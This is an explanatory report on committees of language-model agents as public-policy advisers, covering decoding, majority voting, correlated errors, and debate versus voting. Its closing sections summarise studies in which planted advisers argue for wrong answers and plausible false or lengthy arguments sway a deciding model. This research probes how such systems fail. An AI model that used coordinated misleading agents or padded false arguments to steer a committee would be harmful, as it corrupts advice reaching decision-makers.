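# AI committees as advisers on public policy, and what must be shown before they are trusted

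## What an AI committee is and how one reaches a recommendation

An AI committee is a group of language-model agents that exchange arguments on one question and produce a joint recommendation or a report of their positions. In public policy, the question might be how to finance health care, which asylum rule to adopt, or whether to make companies audit their AI systems. The recommendation is the option the committee ends with, and the people who receive the advice make the decision. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, reported that the United Arab Emirates had already launched an AI adviser to its Cabinet.

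### Models, prompts, agents and personas

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) says a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens of writing until it can estimate, for any stretch of text, how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model can produce a whole argument for a single public health insurer this way. Further training, on sample instructions with good answers and on people's rankings of rival answers, makes the model follow instructions instead of merely continuing them.

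A prompt is the text that a model receives before it generates anything. It has to contain the instructions, the facts of a case and any earlier messages, and it can't exceed a maximum length called the context window. A model does not carry one conversation over into the next by itself, so one committee member can "read" what another wrote only if software pastes the words into the reader's prompt.

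An agent is a language model inside a program that runs it repeatedly, keeps a record of what has happened and acts on the output. Many agents search the web or execute code. A committee member can be much simpler, able only to add messages to the discussion and vote at the end. Members can also run on the same model. In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) used the same OpenAI model for all five members of some committees and mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in others.

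A persona is the identity, interest or ethical outlook that a prompt assigns to a committee member. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) assigns each persona with one extra message, which describes a perspective on the topic and instructs the agent to adopt it consistently and express its positions "naturally as your own views". Each agent in a group of five gets a different persona. If all five run on the same model, only these few sentences of prompt distinguish them at the start. A persona can also be an office. Shimao and colleagues used a Chair and four members with mandates for welfare, rights, equity and security. Some committees have no personas, only labels that tell the speakers apart.

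### Temperature and greedy decoding

The model supplies scores for the possible next tokens, and a separate rule, the decoding rule, picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. The alternative is to sample, which means drawing a token at random with the odds that the model has computed. Temperature, written T, adjusts those odds before the draw. If z is a token's raw score, then

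probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-service agent with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
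|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

With greedy decoding, the model looks up the order every time, whereas with sampling at temperature 1 it does something else in more than a third of runs. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. Barolo notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting and instead lets users adjust how much effort the model spends on reasoning.

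Greedy decoding can give the same output every time for the same prompt when the operator controls everything on the machine. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) replayed the unaltered discussions of a five-member committee token for token. A shared commercial service is less predictable, even with the temperature at zero, because it processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this is enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens that are nearly tied. The model then continues from a slightly different text, which in a committee also goes into the other members' prompts.

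### One run, step by step

The following case is invented, though its options resemble those that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai gave their committee. A country wants every resident to have health insurance within five years, and its parliament has capped public spending on health. A commission must choose among three designs:

- Option A: one public insurer covers everybody, and private insurance only tops it up.
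- Option B: a public plan competes with private plans, and the state subsidises people who cannot afford either.
- Option C: several insurers remain, but all must sell the same basic package at prices that the state controls.

The committee has five members, all AI agents with personas: a chair, an economist from the finance ministry, a hospital doctor, a patients' advocate and an official from a rural district.

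The run begins when each member receives a prompt containing the case, its own persona and a set of common instructions. Under the instructions in the protocol of Shimao and colleagues, each member must argue for a position, update it in light of evidence and dialogue, and keep each message to 110 words. Every message must also include one line in a fixed format, with a preference score for each option (the three scores add up to 1), a confidence figure from 0 to 100 and two short tags. A small program extracts the numbers from that line.

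The members then give their opening views, either independently or in turn. In the software-testing system described in *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025), every agent writes down a proposal, a reason and a confidence score before receiving the others' proposals, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. Agents changed about 20% of the proposals after receiving the full set. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai instead let members speak in turn from the start, so the second speaker's prompt already contains the first speaker's message.

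Suppose the opening round of the health-financing case gives these scores.

| Member | A | B | C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50 |
| Economist | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60 |
| Doctor | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 85 |
| Patients' advocate | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 90 |
| Rural official | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | |

The average for option A is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.30) ÷ 5 = 0.40, and the other two columns are averaged the same way. Researchers track these averages from round to round to see which option a committee is moving towards. The option with the highest average may not be the one that would win a vote. Here, option A has the highest average because two members favour it strongly, but three of the five put option B first.

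The members then discuss the options in rounds. In each round, every member receives the recent part of the transcript and a table of everyone's latest scores, and replies with a new message and new scores. Suppose the doctor writes that a single insurer could pay village clinics a fixed budget, and the rural official's next scores are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The committee's averages move only a little, to 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. But option A is now the first choice of three members, so a vote would now choose it instead.

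Designers also choose how much of the transcript each member receives. In the committees of Shimao and colleagues, five members talk for 20 rounds, producing 100 messages and up to 11,000 words. Each prompt includes only the latest 15 messages, or three rounds, so by the start of round five it contains nothing from the first round unless a later message has repeated it.

The run can end in several ways. Shimao and colleagues have each member cast a private ballot, and a program they call the clerk counts the ballots to find the majority. The software-testing committee weights each vote by the agent's confidence, so one very confident agent can outvote several hesitant ones. The choice of voting rule can determine which option wins. On the opening scores above, if each member votes for its first choice, a plain majority gives option B by three votes to two, while a confidence-weighted count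 gives option A by 175 points to 150.

Other designs end with a joint statement instead of a vote. A chair or a separate mediator model drafts the statement, the members comment on it, and the drafter revises it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) runs five rounds of this process with agents that represent lawmakers. The agents never exchange messages and their positions stay fixed, so only the mediator's statement of their common ground changes. In the health-financing case, such a statement might recommend option B on condition that the public plan opens in rural districts first, a result that a vote among the three options could not produce.

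### Four uses that are easy to confuse

Much the same software can serve quite different purposes, and what counts as success depends on the purpose.

A committee can recommend an option. The commission asks which of the three designs it should adopt, and the committee answers "option B" and gives its reasons. Success here means good advice, which is hard to check because no one can observe the same country under all three designs.

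An AI committee can also set out disagreement. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists the people a policy affects, gives each an agent with a persona and a value system, and reports where the agents disagree and why. The paper calls the system "a deliberation-support tool, not a decision procedure". In the invented case, it might report that the economist and the patients' advocate disagree over who should bear the risk of overspending, without resolving the disagreement. Such a report fails if it omits someone with an important stake in the policy.

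Another use of a committee is prediction, in which agents play the members of a real body to forecast what it will do. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues cite earlier work that simulated roll-call votes in legislatures and voting in the European Parliament. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests, among other things, whether agents can predict if real bills passed. Success is easy to define because the real outcome is already on record or soon will be. But an accurate forecast that parliament will choose option C is no reason to think option C is best.

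The last use is mediation among real people. Participants state their own opinions, and a model drafts a text that they might all accept. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give the example of the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. The system succeeds if the participants endorse the text, and it does not have to generate its own position on health insurance.

Some projects are borderline cases. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses a mediator, but the parties are simulated lawmakers whose positions follow their recorded votes. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), each agent represents a real person and is told to argue for the percentages that person would give to four priorities. One variant is closer to bargaining by proxy than to advice, because the agent is told to overbid. If the person wants 60% for a priority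 and the draft gives it 40%, the agent should demand 100%.

This report is mainly about AI committees that recommend an option. It discusses setting out disagreement as the main alternative, and covers prediction and mediation where they bear on whether a recommendation deserves trust.

### The main hope and the main worry

A committee of several agents is meant to do better than a single model. A single model may get a cost estimate wrong or overlook a group of patients, and the reader may have no way of noticing. In a committee, another member can challenge the estimate, and a member with the persona of a rural official may raise the distance to the nearest hospital when nobody else has. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say the usual motive for such systems is the expectation that agents can "compensate for one another's mistakes". Personas and models from different companies should also widen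 the range of viewpoints, so that the minister gets the objections along with the recommendation.

A committee's transcript may be persuasive even when its result is arbitrary. Suppose five members object, concede and finally settle on option B. The same committee might have settled on option A, with an equally convincing transcript, if someone had worded the case slightly differently or run it again. A minister with only one transcript cannot tell whether the arguments produced the decision, which is why Shimao and colleagues ran their committees many times and on reworded versions of the same case.

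## Whether more members make the advice more reliable

The hope that committee members will correct one another's mistakes is partly a hope about numbers. One adviser may be wrong, but five are less likely to be wrong together, and thirty less likely still. The argument has three premises:

1. Each member is right more often than not.
2. Members err independently, so one member's mistake does not make the same mistake by another more likely.
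3. The question has a right answer.

If all three hold, a majority vote is more reliable than a single member, and a vote among more members is more reliable still. The argument is only about counting votes, so it works even if the members never communicate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument in 1785. Suppose that an odd number n of members choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member independently picks the correct one with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is

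P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k members are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. For five members who are each right 70% of the time:

- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
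- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. As the committee grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half, but falls towards 0 if p is below one half, because most members then usually choose the wrong option.

| Members | Majority right, if each member is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each member is right 40% of the time |
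|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 15 | 95% | 21% |

These figures average over close and unanimous votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that with fourteen advisers at p = 0.7, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only about 84% of the time when the vote is eight to six. By the same reasoning, a committee of five such advisers is right 99% of the time when it is unanimous, 93% when it splits four to one, and 70% when it splits three to two. A three-to-two vote, such as the first vote in the invented health-financing case, is therefore no more reliable than asking one member.

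Whether current models are right more often than not depends on the question and the form of the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models. The models' accuracy on 305 multiple-choice questions ranged from 58% to 91%. When they had to write their own answers, which is closer to advising a minister, none scored above about 0.45 out of 1 on an automatic measure of factual correctness.

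A model's average accuracy can also be a misleading guide to whether adding members helps. Suppose that 70% of questions are easy and every member gets them right, while every member gets the hard ones wrong. Each member is right 70% of the time, and so is a majority vote of any size, because p is 0 on every hard question.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Now suppose that the five members judge separately half the time, as the theorem assumes. The other half of the time they share one draw, meaning that all five give the same answer, which is right with probability 0.7. The majority is then right with probability

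0.5 × 0.837 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.768

or about 77%. The gain over a single member has shrunk from 14 points to 7. Adding members can't restore it, because on the shared occasions a committee of a thousand is still right only 70% of the time. The total can never pass 85%.

Members can give the same answer because they run on the same model, or because different models have learned the same habit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which four models all answered 1900 kilojoules per mole. The expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit. All four models had followed the usual convention for units. In the health-financing case, every member might rely on the same few well-known studies of other countries to estimate the savings from a single insurer.

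Statisticians summarise this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when members' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. In the example above it is 0.5. A formula from survey statistics converts it into an effective number of independent members:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At an illustrative correlation of ρ = 0.6, five members are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3.4 = 1.47 independent ones, and 32 members are equivalent to 32 ÷ 19.6 = 1.63. The extra 27 members add about a sixth of one independent member. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, or 1.67 here, however large the committee is.

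The formula treats every pair of members as equally correlated. It gives the noise in the members' average, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) calculates that accuracy for three equally accurate members, using a standard model of correlated votes. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the majority's accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value to that of a single member. At p = 0.7, it falls from 78% to 70%.

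### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Some of the overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, so the models a government would most want on a committee are also the most likely to choose the same wrong answer when they err.

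Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models' majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. People are not fully independent either, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

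Choosing members from different developers helps less than one might expect. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured correlations among 15 models from nine developers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

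| Study | Task | Error correlation, same developer | Error correlation, different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Broad mix of questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The largest drop is in the last row, but it hardly affected how often two models accepted the same false claim. That rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same developer and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The reason is that shared mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two members are wrong with probabilities e₁ and e₂, then

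probability that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two members are each wrong on 30% of questions, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 16.6% to 14.5%. But if the member who brings the lower correlation is wrong on 35% of questions, both are wrong on 16.2%, so most of the benefit is lost.

Committees that run on a single model have even less variety. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard multiple-choice questions to copies of one small model. Before the copies exchanged any messages, their agreement was already about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.51 on mathematics problems with open numerical answers.

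Giving copies of a model different information can help a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) ran one model with three different sets of context to identify speakers at city council meetings. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best of the three. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

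The value of a vote also depends on the alternative. A vote often does worse than the best single member. In the Colombian law test, the 15 models together scored 84%, while the best one scored 91%. Kohli's panel roughly tied with its best judge on one set of sentences and trailed it on two others. But for an untried reform, a ministry has no answer key with which to identify the best model. The vote did better than the average member, scoring 84% against about 75% in the Colombian test and 72% against about 68% on the first of Kohli's sets. A vote can therefore protect a ministry that might otherwise have picked a weak model.

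### Bias in larger groups

Condorcet's theorem predicts that a committee will converge on the right answer as it grows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that larger groups of interacting agents can converge more firmly even when there is no right answer.

Their agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters and included no instruction to reach agreement across the whole group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. To study very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history,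 and simulated the game from those probabilities.

They then compared the word a single agent favoured at the start with the word groups of 24 settled on. Interaction sometimes magnified an existing preference, and it also created preferences where single agents had none. GPT-4o agents began neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in 100%. In other cases the group reversed the individual preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent would not have revealed the direction of the group's bias, because groups running on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though their starting preferences were nearly identical.

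Unlike the agents in this game, members of a policy committee exchange arguments and earn no points for matching. But when the researchers tested a version in which agents gave short justifications, bias still grew with group size. If a committee's recommendation varies less from run to run after it is enlarged, the extra members may have made the advice more accurate or made a bias more consistent, and you can't tell which from the recommendations alone.

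### Whether diversity can beat ability

Another argument for a mixed committee is that its members can improve on each other's solutions, which does not depend on their errors cancelling out. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model a search for the best solution to a problem. In one version, the possible solutions lie on a circle and each has a score. A solver checks points at certain fixed distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher score, and stops when it finds none. In a team, when one member gets stuck, the next continues from the same point, and the team stops only when every member is stuck.

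In this model, a team picked at random from a large, diverse pool can outperform a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes the gain to combining tools, since one member's method can improve on another's result.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that no solver can find the best solution from every starting point, but that no solver ever makes a solution worse. Whenever the search stops short of the best solution, at least one solver in the pool must be able to improve on it. All solvers must also score solutions in the same way and recognise a better one when they reach it.

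Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls the arguments that it does "fundamentally flawed" and a misuse of mathematics. Much of the conclusion does follow from the assumptions, because if the top performers are nearly identical, a team of them can do little better than one alone. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and judged them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They accept that diversity may sometimes matter more than ability, but find that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

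A committee of models from several developers meets these assumptions only in part. The strongest models resemble one another, as the argument supposes. In the Colombian law test, models grouped by ability more than by developer. But this does not mean that a weaker model can make progress where a stronger one gets stuck, since the weaker model may just make more mistakes.

The bigger difficulty is recognising the better answer. For 98% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, partly by luck, since 15 attempts at a question with four options will often include the right one. But the vote got only 84% right, because nothing identified the correct answer when a minority gave it. A committee choosing between health-insurance designs has no equivalent of the tests a software team can run to see which version works.

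Mixing models can still help when designers measure how much the models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated the differences among 38 models by checking how well their responses compressed together, since similar texts take up less space when compressed together. They then picked groups of five models that differed widely. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This gain in accuracy is modest, and it does not show how mixing models affects the stability of a recommendation.

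### Questions with no agreed right answer

Many policy choices are partly about values. In the health-financing case, the economist and the patients' advocate might agree on each design's cost, waiting times and clinic closures but still rank the designs differently, because one cares more about the risk of overspending and the other about access to care. Neither would be mistaken, so there is no probability p of being right to put into Condorcet's formula. A vote of 30 to 2 would show what the members favour under their prompts, and adding 100 more members would only measure that more precisely.

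In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) used five small models to rate four London restaurants from 474 customer reviews. Combining the models' ratings made the winner more consistent across reruns. Because the combined score was an average, the winner's lead could not exceed its lead in the most favourable model. No restaurant was clearly best once the researchers allowed for uncertainty about the sample of customers, and there was no clear winner in the customers' own star ratings either. Changing which customers were in the sample altered the winner far more often than rerunning the models did. For a policy committee, the corresponding choice is whose interests the personas represent, and adding models does not settle it.

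The argument from numbers can still help with the factual parts of a decision. A commission could ask its AI committee whether option A would exceed the spending cap by the fifth year, or whether option B would insure every resident by the deadline. It could take a separate vote on each question and leave people to weigh the answers. But even with independent members, errors accumulate across the questions. If a recommendation rests on four findings, each with an 84% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, all four will be right only about half the time.

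Many of these factual questions are forecasts, and models share errors there too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much flawed reasoning the models share, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

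People can at least use disagreement to decide where to check. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 91% of the items on which all nine judges agreed, and on 63% of the rest. Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some of the errors on which members agree, even without an answer key. The committee's operator asks each member about a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for instance that option A will cost more than a stated sum and that it will not. If two members accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses a shared error if both members accept the false claim and reject the true one.

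## Whether discussion improves on a simple vote

A committee can take a majority vote without discussion. Discussion takes more computation, because every member has to read the others' messages and answer again, so it ought to improve on the result of a vote alone.

If discussion spreads information, groups should sometimes reach a right answer that few or none of their members gave at the start. If discussion exposes errors, members should switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than from right to wrong.

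Members should also revise their views for good reasons, but it is harder to detect whether they do. A member can write the same message whether it gave in to an argument or to a majority. Researchers have to vary the arguments and the number of supporters separately to find out which changes members' views.

A committee that discusses and then votes may beat a single model only because it votes. A fair test of discussion therefore compares the committee's final vote with a vote by the same members before any of them has read another's answer.

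### Debate against voting

Du and colleagues described the standard format, called multi-agent debate, in 2023. Several agents answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and answers again, usually for two or three rounds. A majority vote often decides the final answer. Much of the later work reported gains over a single model's first answer, which is a weak baseline.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used the stronger one. They tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to professional medicine, and tried three debate formats with two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy, using the best-scoring version of debate for each model.

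| Model | Single agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

On average, debate scored higher than a single agent, but a vote without debate scored higher still. With Qwen, the vote led because of its mathematics results, especially in simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the best debate format scored 76%. On the other five sets, debate led by about one point on average. With Llama, the vote led on six of the seven sets. A larger Qwen model, tested on two of the sets, did about equally well with either method.

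Giving the agents personas made a difference on one subject. When the five agents played a general assistant, a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, debate scored 84% on the medical questions and the vote scored 82%. On school mathematics, with a different set of personas, the vote still scored higher than debate.

### Why counting answers cannot raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, each member attaches a weight to each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the member adds one unit of weight to an answer for every message that supports it.

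Suppose a member starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads five messages from members with the same belief. On average three of the five support the right answer, so

expected new belief = (6 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.6

If four messages in a discussion support the right answer, the belief rises to 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67; if only two do, it falls to 8 ÷ 15 = 0.53. On average, the rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. The belief can still drift far from where it began in a single discussion, amplifying small early differences, but over many discussions members are no more accurate at the end than at the start. The agents' measured accuracy was indeed roughly flat from round to round.

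The model may also explain why a vote can be worse after discussion than before it. Members who have all counted the same messages become more alike, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

Under the model's updating rule, each message adds one unit of weight, whether it contains a decisive calculation or a bare assertion. The model therefore leaves out the influence of better arguments, which is the main benefit expected from discussion. The theorem shows only that discussion cannot make members more accurate on average if they respond solely to how many others hold a view.

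Debate stops being a martingale when right answers are more likely to persist than wrong ones. Freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was right raised the accuracy of five-round debate with Qwen from about 71% to 83%. A ministry could not do this, because it would already need to know the right answer. A practical substitute, letting agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, raised the accuracy of two-round debate to about 76%, roughly level with the simple vote.

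### How the discussion ends, and how long it lasts

Committees that discuss still need a way to decide. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) kept the discussion the same and changed only the decision rule. Three agents with expert personas, all running on a small Llama 3 model, either voted after three rounds or talked until enough of them agreed. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests, while voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tests.

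One task, murder mysteries, inflates the second figure, which averages gaps of 26.4 points on that task, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The small model often failed to follow its instructions when it had to reach consensus on the murder mysteries. A larger Llama model followed them, and the gap on that task disappeared.

Both arms of that comparison include discussion, so it does not test discussion against a plain vote. Kaesberg and colleagues also varied how much the agents talked on the questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased from one to ten, despite an unexplained jump at round ten. Making every agent draft its own answer before reading the others' raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Letting agents see only one another's latest solutions, with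 no conversation, raised it by 7.4. In another test, agents were less likely to challenge a final answer when they also had the transcript that led to it, but their challenges were no better.

### What DeliberationBench compared

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports the most lopsided result against discussion. Picking the best single answer won 82.5% of comparisons, while the best discussion protocol won 13.8%. These figures measure how often a judge preferred each method's answer, not how often it was correct.

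Five small models from different developers each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o, a stronger model, read all five drafts and picked one. In the debate, a separate agent defended each draft with an opening statement, rebuttals and a closing argument, and GPT-4o then picked the winner. Two other protocols asked a single weaker model to rank or score the drafts. They won 3.2% and 0.6%, but they provide little evidence about discussion because neither included an exchange of arguments.

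GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, so in the baseline the same model chose an answer and later marked it. A model is likely to prefer on a second reading what it preferred on the first. Kaushal and Singh checked the verdicts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had written one of the five drafts. It agreed with GPT-4o on 68% of comparisons overall and on 78% of the baseline's wins. The baseline would still have come out ahead, though probably by less.

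The benchmark did not include a majority vote. Its results suggest that GPT-4o chose no better after reading arguments defending the drafts than it did from the drafts alone, even on questions where the drafts disagreed most. The debate also used about two and a half times as many tokens.

### Why members change their minds

When a committee moves from a three-to-two split to unanimity, the transcript seems to show persuasion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested how much of this movement the other members cause. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 individual answers. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions:

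- with no information about the others, only a request to reconsider
- with the other four agents' answers
- with the other four agents' answers and their reasoning.

Agents changed 37% of their answers even when they had no information about the other agents. Of the answers that did not change, 29% switched to another agent's answer when the agent saw only what the others had chosen, without their arguments. A smaller group of 487 answers changed only when the agent also saw the others' reasoning.

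| What it took to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The bottom row comes closest to testing whether agents revise their answers for good reasons, because these agents changed their answers after hearing arguments but not after a request or a head count. When they did, they went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right.

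Discussion had limited room to help, partly because in almost half of the cases where an agent was wrong and did not change its answer on its own, none of the other four agents had the right answer either. When at least one did, helpful switches were more common than harmful ones, after the researchers adjusted for how many agents supported each side. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 42% after solitary reconsideration to 46% after full discussion. But discussion used 57% more tokens without making the committee's vote more accurate. The vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions, because discussion corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong.

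When Hao and colleagues chose the other four agents' answers themselves, accuracy rose from 6% if none of the four was right to 14% if one was, 61% if two were and 89% if three were. A lone member with the right answer, such as a rural official who has found the flaw in a plan, would seldom convince a committee like this one.

Bad arguments also persuaded models to adopt wrong answers. On 500 cases selected because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when another agent merely stated it, 78% when the answer came with text that resembled reasoning but solved nothing, and 87% when it came with a plausible false argument. The rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were lower, at 20%, 12% and 37%, so empty reasoning persuaded it less often than a bare statement did. The rate of spontaneous answer changes ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so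 an operator would have to measure it for each model on a committee.

### Social pressure

In many committees one agent makes the final decision, such as a chair that reads the others' views and writes the recommendation. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such an agent decides when some of its advisers are wrong. One model chose an answer after reading the answers and reasons of five others. The researchers varied how many of the five were told to argue for the same wrong answer, from none to all. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools.

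Most of the models withstood one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five advisers, a majority, were misleading. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five were misleading. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, showed the same pattern.

Following three advisers out of five makes sense when the advisers judge independently. Here the three agreed because they had been given the same instruction, but the deciding model treated their agreement as if they had judged independently. The chair of an ordinary committee can face the same problem without any sabotage if the members share an error.

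A single adviser could also gain influence by writing more. When Ko and colleagues lengthened one misleading adviser's argument from a sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on questions about stereotypes fell by about 10 points, even though the questions contained the answer. Capping message length, as Shimao and colleagues did at 110 words, removes some of this advantage.

### Judging a discussion without an answer key

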